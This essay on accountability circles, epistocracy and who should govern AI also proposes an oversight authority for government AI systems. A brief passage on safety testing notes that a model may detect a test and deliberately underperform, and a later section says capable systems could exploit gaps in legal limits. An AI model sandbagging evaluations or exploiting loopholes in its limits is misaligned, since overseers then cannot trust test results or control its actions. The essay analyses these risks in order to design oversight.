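Every mechanism for holding an institution to account gives power to someone who might also abuse it. If a court checks the Public Protector, somebody must check the court. This chain can only continue forever, end with somebody whom nobody checks, or form a circle in which the institutions check one another.

Most constitutions make institutions accountable to one another. In South Africa the Public Protector investigates ministers, courts review the Public Protector, and parliament can remove both judges and the Public Protector. Some countries also let one independent body choose the members of another. In Saint Lucia the commission that runs the civil service nominates the director of audit, and in Botswana the commission that selects judges appoints the people who draw electoral boundaries. Bulmer explains that a neutral and competent body can probably recognise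 the same qualities in others, but that if the appointing body becomes partisan, its influence may quickly spread.

The value of a circle depends on whether its members are likely to fail together. Suppose each of three bodies has a 10 per cent chance of capture over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three fall is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. If one majority appoints all three, whatever captures one will probably capture the rest, and the chance is close to 10 per cent, a hundred times higher.

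Real countries are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that one party gains control of all the appointments at once, and that separate accidents account for the rest of each body's 10 per cent risk. The chance that all three fall is then about 2.1 per cent. If the bodies were fully independent, adding a fourth would cut the risk to 0.01 per cent. Here it would barely lower the risk, because adding watchdogs does not reduce the 2 per cent chance that one party controls all the appointments.

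In Fiji, a shared source of risk is built into the appointments system. A single commission appoints the electoral commission, the auditor general, the police commissioner, the governor of the national bank and several others. The prime minister, the attorney general and two people chosen by the prime minister hold four of its six seats, so the opposition is represented but cannot block an appointment. Opposition representatives have at times refused to attend. Gómez Yuri and Loayza Jordán see a similar weakness in the older separation of powers, because one party can control both the legislature and the executive.

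Independent risks also have a drawback. If three bodies each face a separate 10 per cent risk of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 27 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if all three would be captured together. This matters little if captured bodies merely stay silent, because one honest body can still raise the alarm, but it matters a great deal if any one body can disqualify a candidate on its own. Requiring two specified bodies to agree on a disqualification would cut the chance that captured bodies could impose one to 1 per cent. But there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the two was captured and could block a justified disqualification. For a power that can decide an election, that trade-off is probably worthwhile.

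Designers can make joint capture less likely by giving different people a say in appointments. Tucker wants a "dual key", so that no single politician can fill a committee with allies. A president and a legislature can hold the two keys, although this helps only when different parties control them. Staggered terms delay a government from appointing a majority. If a commission has five members who serve ten years each, and one seat falls vacant every two years, a government with a four-year term can fill two seats. It needs to win another election before it can fill a third. Staggering therefore doesn't stop a government that keeps winning elections, as Orbán's did four times in a row.

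When the same politicians appoint several of the officials who check them, capture becomes easier but not certain. Choosing a Public Protector takes 60 per cent of South Africa's National Assembly, and Zuma's party had enough seats to choose Madonsela without other parties' votes. Zuma had also made Mogoeng chief justice. Both ruled against him. Dismissing Madonsela would have taken a two-thirds vote, and his party no longer had that many seats when she published her report. Officials who are harder to dismiss than to appoint have some freedom to rule against the people who chose them.

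A circle also needs help from people no government appoints. *Independent Institutions* (Hickey and Rivera, 2025) reports on a meeting of 28 officials, advocates and researchers, mostly from countries in conflict or transition. The participants named manipulated funding among the most common obstacles to their work, and said that alliances with civil society and the media make it politically damaging to underfund or abolish an institution. Outsiders can also start a process that officials would rather avoid. The Nkandla investigation, for example, began because several South Africans, only one of them a member of parliament, complained to the Public Protector.

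## Whether technical expertise justifies authority over AI

People needed no special training to doubt that a swimming pool at Nkandla was a security measure, but few voters or legislators know enough to judge whether an AI model is safe to release. Some people conclude that experts should make that decision, which is an argument for technocracy. The most general form of technocracy is epistocracy, which gives people political authority because they know more than others.

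### The case for experts

AI companies release new models every few months, while a statute can take years to pass. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe parliaments and regulators as struggling to keep pace with new technologies. An expert body could change a testing rule in weeks.

Safety tests are also hard to interpret. If a model fails when testers ask it to help design a biological weapon, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may have detected the test and performed below its ability. A legislator who sees only the score cannot tell which of these happened. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Kris Rose (2026), who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, names the lack of AI expertise in government as one cause of paralysis. Rose gives the example of Colorado, which repealed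 and replaced its main AI law.

Mistakes may also be severe. Legislators can change a bad speed limit after a few crashes, but if a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage would be done before anyone could amend the law.

These are good reasons to involve experts, but they don't show that experts should have the final say. A minister could act as quickly as a regulator and, as Tucker pointed out, experts can give advice without holding power. Justifying their authority also requires an argument about who has the right to decide.

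### Brennan's argument from competence

The American philosopher Jason Brennan offers such an argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He considers a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, or because of a conspiracy theory, or because the defendant is Muslim. Brennan thinks the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict and the government would be wrong to enforce it, even if the verdict is correct and even if the same jury decided all its other cases well.

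Brennan draws a general "competence principle" from this. Under this principle, it is unjust to take people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision that is incompetent or made by incompetent people. Because governments impose their decisions by force and the stakes are often high, the principle applies to ministers and judges, and also to the voters who ultimately choose them.

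Brennan would restrict voting to people who pass an exam. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that this would be unjust too, because reasonable people could object to any such exam. But he compares it to the voting age, which also excludes some competent people by drawing a crude line. He argues that universal suffrage is worse because it is more like enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. He concedes that a governing party might capture the exam, and suggests trying it first in a single American state. A Cato Institute review of his later book describes an "epistocratic council" that could veto any democratic decision, which is closer to an AI regulator than the exam is.

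The competence principle is especially persuasive for AI because a bad decision could kill people who had no part in it, and voters have little reason to study safety tests when a single vote will almost certainly change nothing. A legislature that approved a dangerous model on a hunch would treat the public much as the careless jury treated the defendant.

But the jury analogy also supports letting non-experts decide after hearing from experts. Jurors are seldom experts on fingerprints, but a trial can be competent if they listen properly to people who are. Brennan himself allows that a voter who knows nothing about the candidates might vote competently by following a well-informed sister. A legislature that chose good advisers and listened to them could satisfy the competence principle in the same way.

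### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, agrees with Brennan that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more than others about which are better. He denies that this knowledge gives anyone a right to rule, and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks this basis must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and he does not count as reasonable, for example, the view that one's own race should rule.

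Brennan answers that he never said experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people should not be. The difference is real if most adults could pass a competence exam with some effort. It nearly disappears if only a few thousand people can judge an advanced AI model, because disqualifying everyone else would leave those few in charge.

Reasonable people also disagree about who the experts are. Some respected AI researchers think a catastrophe is quite likely, while others think the fear of one distracts from harms that are already happening. To decide which of them to obey, a citizen needs some of the expertise she lacks. *Authority and Expertise* uses this difficulty to argue against epistocracy, claiming that citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over them all. In *Finding the Epistocrats*,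 Kogelmann (2022) argues that there is no way to identify politically competent people in the first place.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan replies that no plausible system, including democracy, would meet Estlund's standard. If he is right, the standard is too strict, but this only removes an objection to rule by experts and does not explain what would entitle them to rule.

Estlund's objection also leaves room for an expert regulator set up by an elected legislature. The regulator's authority comes from the legislature, and expertise is only the reason for choosing the regulator's members. Estlund says he is not sure he would want to reject the extra power that judges and appointed officials have. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy itself produces a form of rule by the knowledgeable that escapes the usual objections. A regulator under an ordinary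 statute could fit that description, but one that later legislatures could not change would need further justification.

### Hidden bias among experts

Estlund's other worry, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), is that experts may share traits that cancel the benefit of their knowledge. He discusses John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, and grants that education helps people to govern wisely. If educated people are mostly rich, white or male, one could give the extra votes only to a sample of them that matches the population in those respects. But the sample might still contain a higher proportion of racists than the population does, which would be hard to test, or have some harmful trait that nobody has thought of. He thinks it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect such a trait, given how often past arrangements of this kind, such as literacy tests for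 voters in the American South, served the people they favoured.

The suspicion that experts are biased is easy to make specific for AI, because few people become experts on advanced AI by chance. Many engineers entered the field because the technology excited them, and many safety researchers because it frightened them. Both groups may interpret ambiguous evidence to fit the excitement or fear they started with. A panel with equal numbers of each would get the right answer only if their biases happened to cancel out.

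Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some kinds of epistocracy escape the objection entirely, and that against the others it relies on questionable empirical assumptions. Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, argues that the same reasoning also counts against democracy. Real electorates are skewed, since older and richer people vote more in many countries. The possibility of bias therefore can't settle the matter, but it is more worrying in a small technical field, because outsiders will find the errors harder to notice.

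### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), bases democracy on a principle of public equality, which requires laws to treat people as equals in ways they can see. Like Waldron, he starts from the fact that people disagree about justice. They cannot tell from a law's content whether its makers gave their interests fair weight, because they disagree about what fair weight would be. But they can see whether they had an equal say. Christiano concludes that people who disagree can still treat one another publicly as equals by settling their disputes democratically.

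Suppose a panel of experts approves a model that will speed up medical research and put many translators out of work. The panel may have weighed the translators' interests fairly, but the translators have no way of knowing that. If they ask, they will get a technical report. If an elected legislature had made the decision, the translators could at least have voted for its members on the same terms as everyone else.

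This objection applies when the panel decides whether the medical benefits are worth the lost jobs. It does not apply to measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers, which treats nobody as inferior even if only specialists can do it.

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) also disputes Brennan's view of what voters can achieve. He accepts that between 30 and 60 per cent of people get basic questions about politics wrong. But he argues that if this made them helpless, democracies would serve them badly, and in fact democracies do much better than any self-described epistocracy. Groups that gained the vote also saw their interests advance. Black Americans in the South lost much of their public funding for education after they lost the vote in the late nineteenth century, and recovered it fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Christiano explains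 that people can act sensibly without understanding everything because they rely on others, as they rely on doctors and mechanics.

This is good evidence about schools, where voters notice the results, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because voters may have no experience to learn from until the first one happens.

### Collective moral achievement

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Sean Donahue (2025) considers the extreme case of an AI that governs because it is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or together. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. But he thinks a people governed this way would still lack an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

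Donahue's objection concerns the achievements of a people as a whole, which differ from those of individuals. A country that abolishes the death penalty after decades of argument has arguably achieved something. If an AI ruler abolished it, the country would have a better law but could take little credit for it. He concludes that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity for such achievements, so the objection also applies to rule by human experts.

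The objection is much weaker against a regulator with one narrow job. A country that leaves AI safety tests to experts can still earn credit or blame for its prisons, its wars and its treatment of the poor. Setting up a strict regulator and obeying it when that is expensive might even count as an achievement. And if experts were much better at preventing a catastrophe, most people would probably give up the credit for preventing it themselves. Donahue's point matters more for larger questions. Whether to build machines that outperform humans at almost everything is one of the biggest moral choices a society could face, and a society that left it to a panel would lose a good deal.

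### Authority or coercion

Experts might also choose the values that AI systems follow. Making a system follow chosen values is called alignment. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare leaving the choice of values to experts on ethics and other norms with giving it to everyone affected. They ask what could be wrong with leaving it to experts even if the results were good.

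One possible complaint about letting technical experts control AI is that it gives them illegitimate authority, meaning a power to issue commands that others have reason to obey. Another is that it lets them coerce people by restricting what they are free to do. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing complaint. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat does not command its user to become a vegetarian. If anyone is coercing the user, it is whoever chose the rule against buying meat.

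For this complaint to favour a democratic approach, they argue, its supporters must establish four things:

1. An AI's rules can really coerce its users.
2. The coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. An expert-led approach could not deal with the problem.

All four claims are open to dispute. Whether the assistant coerces anyone depends on the alternatives. A user who can easily switch to another assistant is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket, but that changes if one assistant becomes the only practical way to shop. The second claim also contains a tension, because critics of the experts say that nobody can be certain about moral questions, yet they need to be fairly confident that coercion is wrong. People may also reject the rules of a democratic process, and whatever everyone can agree on may be too little to regulate anything.

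Experts could try to prevent coercion by making sure that several differently aligned systems are available. They could also try to justify it with a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that buying meat is a serious wrong, with a cost of 10, and a 70 per cent chance that it is harmless. Refusing the order inconveniences the user, at a cost of 2. Allowing it has an expected cost of

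0.3 × 10 = 3

so the assistant should refuse, although the panel thinks the purchase is probably harmless. The answer depends on the 10 and the 2, and the user can reasonably ask who chose them.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable. This is sensible for disputes like the one about meat, but not for catastrophic risks. A dangerous model can harm people who never use it, however many safe ones are on the market. A regulator may therefore have to ban it for everyone, and nobody can avoid a ban by switching to a competitor. The regulator would also be giving companies orders, so its authority would need justifying too.

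### A limit on the risk of catastrophe

Suppose a law creates an authority that must block any AI model whose chance of causing a million deaths in its first year is above a certain limit. The law lets the authority choose the limit. One model under review is expected to save 300 lives in that year through better medicine.

Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths would accept any risk below 300 in a million, or 3 in 10,000. Others would be stricter. They may think that a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate ones, because they could destroy a society, or that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If w is how many times worse they consider a death in the catastrophe than a death the model would prevent, their limit is

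300 / (1,000,000 × w)

The limit is 3 in 10,000 when w is 1 and 3 in 100,000 when w is 10. If the testers estimate the risk at 1 in 10,000, the authority should release the model if w is 1 and block it if w is 10. Estimating the risk and the lives saved is technical work, but testing the model cannot determine the right value of w.

The authority also has to consider who bears the risk. Suppose a different model has a risk of 1 in 2,000, or 500 expected deaths. Most of the lives it saves are in the authority's own country, but most of the deaths would be elsewhere.

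| | Deciding country | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Expected deaths | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Net effect | +215 | −415 | −200 |

An authority that served only its own citizens would approve this model, and those citizens might also approve it in a referendum. Taking the decision away from experts would therefore not make it fair to the people who bear most of the risk, since they have no vote in that country.

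Even estimating a model's risk of catastrophe is not purely technical. If the evidence supports anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the model meets a limit of 3 in 10,000 on the low figure and exceeds it on the high one. Which figure to use depends partly on whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release a dangerous one. A limit for each model can also hide the total risk. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and companies release fifty models exactly at it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. Experts can point this out, but they have no special standing to decide whether 5 per cent is acceptable.

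### Whether citizens can set the ends and experts the means

A common reply is that citizens should decide what they want and experts should work out how to get it. Rose proposes this for AI, where the public would define values and priorities and experts would provide the technical implementation. Christiano has long defended a similar division of labour. In the example, an elected legislature would set the limit and the authority would only estimate the risk. This is clearly better than letting the authority do both, but the division is hard to maintain.

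Different ways of meeting the same risk limit can harm different interests. Suppose a company could bring its model's risk below the limit either by scanning every user's conversations for signs of weapon-making or by selling access only to licensed institutions. Both are equally safe, but scanning reduces privacy, while licensing shuts out ordinary people. An expert who chooses between them is therefore making a political decision. The authority could instead publish the options and let elected politicians choose, but this would be slower, and speed was an argument for using experts.

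It is also unclear how to find out what citizens want. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, examine tools that use AI to gather and summarise public opinion. They argue that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it, and warn against using such tools to make binding decisions. People might reject "a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths" but accept "100 expected deaths and 300 lives saved", even though both could describe the same model. Experts who word the question would then influence the ends as well.

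Voters also have to judge whether officials are pursuing the ends they were given. In *Values Only Voting* (2017), Brennan quotes Christiano's admission that citizens can hardly know enough to judge how best to achieve their aims. Christiano's comparison with a mechanic helps when results are visible, since a driver can tell whether the car starts, but much less when the concern is rare catastrophes. A careless authority that allowed a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe every year would still have about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years. Voters would have to rely on published risk estimates and on rival experts who could challenge them.

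### Experts inside the regulated companies

Those rivals may be hard to find, because much of the expertise is inside the companies that the authority would regulate. These companies built the models, hold the training records, and can usually pay experts more than a government can. A regulator can hire their former employees, borrow their tests, or turn to outside evaluators, but the evaluators often need a company's permission to examine a model closely. Central banks are in a stronger position because they do not depend on commercial banks for the expertise to set interest rates.

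A small bias in the estimate can undo a carefully chosen limit. Suppose the legislature sets the limit at 3 in 10,000 and a model's true risk is 5 in 10,000. If the company is sincerely optimistic and reports half the true risk, 2.5 in 10,000, the model will pass. Protecting the authority from politicians would not prevent this. Khaitan's principle is that a guarantor should be independent of whoever is tempted to break the rule. By that principle, an AI authority would need at least as much independence from the companies as from politicians.

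Critics of the European Union's AI Act say that industry already has too much influence over decisions about AI. The Act requires risk management and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. The law presumes that a company that follows their standards has complied. Unver (2026) argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that industry and technical experts typically dominate such standard-setting, while civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. The stand
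bodies then settle questions about acceptable risk and fairness as though they were technical.

Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, makes a similar complaint about how the Act itself was written. He says industry groups such as DigitalEurope noticeably influenced its wording, and that the consultations were largely inaccessible to ordinary citizens.

The criticism is stronger against the standards than against the Act. The elected European Parliament and ministers from national governments approved the Act, including its list of banned uses. Alrawi's main example also fits his argument imperfectly. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud, and it disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality. The authorities falsely accused one single mother and ordered her to repay €30,000. This was a grave injustice, but the authorities worked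 under ministers who answered to an elected parliament, so they were not independent experts escaping democratic control.

The case better supports Alrawi's proposal for public forums that include the people whom AI systems affect most. Estlund thinks the claim that victims of injustice know best what justice requires is as open to dispute as Mill's claim about the educated. A safer argument for including them is that they deserve a hearing because the decisions affect them, whether or not they are wiser than anyone else.

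### Whom the public trusts

According to Rose, nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. Rose also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government significantly less than Republicans did, which Rose thinks is probably because Republicans were in power. If so, trust in a government overseer may change with elections, which could give an independent body an advantage.

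The survey is evidence of sociological legitimacy, so it cannot settle Estlund's question about what makes the experts boss. Respondents were also asked about independent experts, the kind in short supply. People might have less trust in a panel of mostly former AI company employees.

Rose argues that involving the public would build trust, and cites Taiwan as an example. Audrey Tang, the former digital minister, says trust there rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after the government adopted new ways of consulting citizens. But a different party took power in 2016, and many people admired Taiwan's response to the pandemic in 2020, so it is hard to say how much the consultation contributed.

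Trust in experts may also fall once they have real power, as Zürn argues it did for courts and central banks. Americans who say they trust independent experts on AI have not yet seen those experts use such power, for example by banning a product that many Americans use every day.

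## An AI oversight branch with power over elected governments

Governments use AI as well as regulate it, and a regulator that answers to ministers is badly placed to stop the government from misusing it. Some scholars therefore want a separate check on the state's AI systems. The most ambitious version would be a guarantor institution that could inspect a government's AI and switch it off.

### Staff who may not refuse

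O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that American presidents are restrained by the people who work for them. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and a duty to uphold the law, and they lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have good reasons to refuse an unlawful order. When South Korea's president sent soldiers to parliament in 2024, some were slow to obey, which helped members to meet and vote. An AI system built to obey would not hesitate, because it would not fear prosecution or suffer a crisis of conscience. One system could also eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, whereas a single bad official can do only limited harm.

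O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add that AI staff would not leak. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because insiders spoke up. But human conscience is an unreliable check, since other people committed those abuses.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes five ways AI could strengthen an American president. AI-driven attacks could justify permanent emergency powers. Automated surveillance could catch every breach of every law, including trivial ones that Congress never expected anyone to prosecute. Personalised propaganda could drown out critics, and secret military systems could act before anyone reviewed them. AI could also give the president real control over nearly three million federal employees.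 A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never thought about.

If officials are accountable only when they answer to an elected president, as Chief Justice Roberts argues in *Slaughter*, then a machine that applied the president's preferences to every decision would seem to make government more democratic. Rozenshtein considers that conclusion absurd and thinks some bureaucratic friction protects liberty. But a civil servant who quietly delays a lawful policy also frustrates the people who voted for it, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI could make government more responsive. The case for a check is therefore strongest for unlawful orders and for uses of AI that help a government stay in power.

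Engineers could also build systems that refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe supports this but warns that the law will always have gaps, and that clever systems will be good at finding them. Somebody must also decide what the system refuses. A company that sets such limits may be protecting the public, but it is also unelected. The AI company Anthropic, for example, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

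### Inspecting, suspending and vetoing

An authority for government AI could have any of three powers, each harder to justify than the one before.

| Power | What the authority does | What the government can still do | Harm if the authority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Tests a system, reads its records and reports to parliament | Answer the report and keep using the system | Unfair criticism |
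| Suspend | Halts a system for a fixed period | Use human staff, or go to court | Work left undone in the meantime |
| Veto | Stops a system from starting or returning | Redesign it, or get the law changed | A useful service lost for years |

Inspection is mild on this scale because elected officials still make the decision. But it can have serious side effects. Unlike an auditor checking how a ministry spent money, an inspector who reads a police system's records learns whom the police suspect.

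Suspending an AI system can shut down the public service that depends on it. If a welfare office has replaced 2,000 clerks with one AI system, halting the system stops the payments because the clerks are no longer there to make them. An oversight authority might therefore never dare to use its power, or might bring a department to a standstill if it did. The law could reduce this problem by making departments keep enough trained staff, or an older version of the software, to take over essential work, though this would cancel some of the savings from automation.

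A veto is easiest to defend before a department depends on a system. But at that stage the authority has only test results to judge by, and it may block a system that would have worked well.

### A suspension two months before an election

O'Keefe describes a system that combines camera footage, intelligence, purchased data and forms such as mortgage applications. It looks for crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It could find thousands of unnoticed crimes. A malicious government could also use it to scrutinize its opponents and ignore its allies. American defendants find it hard to prove that prosecutors have singled them out.

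Suppose a country's police use a system like this under a law that forbids targeting people for their politics. Two months before an election, an independent authority inspects the system and finds that it has flagged 40 of the opposition's 2,000 campaign workers as suspects, but only 10 of the governing party's 2,000. If both sides' workers were equally likely to be flagged, and each flag were independent, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than 1 in 40,000.

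But the flags may not be independent, because a single inquiry can cover a whole campaign office. The police say they were investigating fraudulent donations to the opposition and cannot publish the files without warning the suspects. The authority suspends the system for 90 days, until after the election. The police expect to lose about 90 leads on violent crimes during that time.

A populist would point out that nobody elected the authority's members, and might suspect that most of them came from universities and AI companies whose staff dislike the government. That suspicion is worth testing, ideally by checking whether the authority treated similar systems the same way under the previous government. But even a biased authority could be right about the 40 and the 10.

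Someone who favours presidential control would worry that voters could hold no one responsible for harm caused by a suspension. If a murderer whom the system would have caught kills again during the suspension, voters cannot punish the authority, and the government can truthfully say that it was not allowed to act. This is a real drawback, but voters can punish a government for spying on its rivals only if they find out, and the spying might help the government win re-election.

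For a political constitutionalist, much depends on who wrote the rule. Here parliament wrote it, so the authority is holding the executive to the law. Waldron accepts that courts may do this. It would be different if the law had required only that police AI be "proportionate", and the authority had decided that 90 leads were not worth the loss of privacy. Citizens reasonably disagree about that, and the authority's members have no better claim to settle it than anyone else.

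The governing party has as clear a conflict of interest here as when it postpones an election, so Ely and Tushnet would both want someone else to decide. Ely's approach also limits the order to restoring a fair contest, and the authority must not time it to embarrass a government it dislikes. A militant democrat might go further and bar the governing party from the election. That would be reckless on this evidence, since the government may be telling the truth about the donations.

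Gratton and Edenhofer's model suggests that the authority's survival depends partly on who loses from its orders over the years. If it mostly halts police systems, parties that promise to be tough on crime will have a lasting reason to abolish it, even if every order was justified. The authority would be politically safer if it also sometimes halted systems that other parties valued, such as one that detects tax evasion, but it should not seek out cases to balance its record.

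The authority needs technical expertise to tell whether the gap is real or a fault in the records. But expertise does not determine how likely persecution must be before the police should lose 90 leads, just as it does not determine the limit on catastrophic risk.

The suspension is probably justified for a few days but not for 90. A narrower order would let the system go on searching for violent offenders but require a judge to approve any use of it against a candidate or campaign worker. A complete exemption would give criminals a reason to volunteer for a campaign. The order could lapse after ten days unless a court confirmed it, which would leave 50 days before the vote. The government would still suffer some embarrassment, but if the authority did nothing and the suspicion was correct, police raids could wreck the opposition's campaign. No later ruling could undo either harm.

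### What AI adds to the problem of guarding the guardians

AI makes it harder to guard the guardians in several ways.

Secrecy is one difficulty. Rozenshtein uses the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for an AI system that officials cannot fully explain and that national security law hides from everyone else. An authority that suspends such a system may have to rely on evidence that it cannot publish. This was also the problem with Romania's annulled election. Judges could hear the evidence in private, with a security-cleared lawyer to challenge it, as Britain does in some terrorism cases. That would protect the parties better than it would protect the public, because voters would still have to take the result on trust.

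Some decisions also happen too fast for any appeal. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the American electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning. Within three minutes, an American system disables the attacker's military networks. An officer hears about it at 3:51, and the president at breakfast. Police work is slower but raises the same problem. If a system opens 50 investigations an hour, it will have opened 3,600 by the time an authority that takes three days orders a halt. A person could approve each one, but Rozenshtein warns that such approval can become a rubber stamp. A more practical safeguard might be a limit set in advance. For example, the system could pause for human review when it exceeds a set number of warrant applications in a day.

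The overseers may also come to rely on the systems they oversee. No human staff could read millions of decisions, so the authority would probably use AI to search them for signs of abuse. If one company's model runs both a police system and its audit, the audit may miss the same errors the police system makes, and the company has little reason to find faults in its own product. Using a different supplier would help, although few companies make the most capable models.

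The authority's access and powers could also be abused. A party that captured the authority could read police files on its rivals, approve its own systems and suspend those of cities run by the opposition. A foreign intelligence service could use the same access to learn how to evade the police. Either would do much more damage than a captured auditor who merely kept quiet. As a precaution, the authority could divide the work so that the people who can read the records cannot order a suspension, and those who order it see only what they need. Inspectors could also work on police premises and be forbidden to take copies. Both measures would slow the authority down.

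### Checks that fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of good government implicitly assume that the people in charge and the people they govern have roughly similar minds. If one check on an institution is weak, the others can compensate. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, for example, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else next time.

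Rost then imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with constitutional authority over a limited field. People would need to evaluate its performance independently to judge its explanations, question its decisions or know when to punish it. If they could not, all three checks would weaken, and people would not know when to overrule the AI, even if the constitution still let them.

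This argument is mainly about an AI that governs, but Rost thinks the same thing can happen to people who oversee AI when a system's abilities grow faster than the tools for understanding it. In the police case, a parliamentary committee, a judge and a newspaper might all examine the suspension. If none of them can assess the system without the authority's technical report, a mistake in that report could mislead all three.

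Critics could object that Rost takes the standards from democratic theories that require citizens to understand and contest decisions, so an AI nobody understands is bound to fail them. Rost replies that not every institution fails these standards, since existing ones get mixed results and central banks do fairly well on accountability. That reply is fair, but Rost's argument is conceptual and does not measure how often checks fail together.

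Some AI systems are opaque only because engineers lack the tools to examine them, and Rost accepts that better tools could solve this. People can also judge some results without understanding how the system produced them. A court can see that a police system flagged four times as many campaign workers from one side, although it may need to know more about the system to find out why. An authority should therefore publish results that outsiders can count, as well as its technical findings.

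### Congress and the courts

O'Keefe's proposal leaves the final decision to elected officials rather than an unelected body. Congress would list the uses of AI most open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country. It would ban AI from these uses by default, with exceptions for testing and for narrow systems that pose less danger. To use any other system for these purposes, the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards and its test results, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. The proposal is modeled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system can do the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as who runs the department.

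Under this plan, a majority in either house could block a system by declining to approve it. But a president whose party controlled both houses could probably get a dangerous one approved. Tushnet sees the same weakness in relying on legislatures to check a government of their own party. The ban would also have to become law first, and Rozenshtein points out that a president can veto limits on presidential power.

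To help Congress judge proposals, O'Keefe suggests a research office that Congress alone controls and that has no power to overrule anybody. The majority and minority parties would share some staff but each have their own experts, making it harder for one party to suppress bad news. O'Keefe does not want Congress to depend on the executive branch for information, yet expects the office to rely heavily on tests by the executive and outside groups, so its staff would have to be good enough to find the flaws in those tests.

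O'Keefe admits that it may seem unwise to trust a gridlocked and unpopular Congress with complex technical decisions, but thinks automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous. O'Keefe notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. This shows that a legislature can manage detail, but not that today's Congress would do it well.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Officials and suppliers who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, but federal prosecutors answer to the president, whose own system would be the one banned. Officials might still fear the next president's prosecutors, and a company that expects to outlast several presidents has more reason to be careful. O'Keefe also suggests that breaking any condition could cancel the approval. In the police case, losing approval would make the system unlawful,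 but someone would still have to show in time that the police had broken a condition.

Courts could do that, if somebody brought a case. But a campaign worker who does not know a system has flagged her cannot complain about it. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that AI will act too quickly for judges to prevent harm, so people could only seek compensation afterwards. They ask whether engineers could design government systems to obey court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress. Either would help if it worked, but outsiders would need a way to check that the government had not disabled it.

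### Europe and pre-release review

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their suppliers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, 2026). These are considerable powers for an unelected body, but they apply to companies. The Commission could use them against the maker of a model that a police system runs on, but they are not designed for judging how the police choose their targets.

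Rost lists general checks on the Commission, including committees of experts from member states, the European Parliament's right to take back delegated powers, and the courts. The Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Rost cites critics who think these formal checks are not enough, because there is too little open political competition over what the Commission does.

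The American arrangement is much less settled. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which the government can review certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The review mainly covers what a model could do in a cyberattack, and the order expressly creates no licence requirement.

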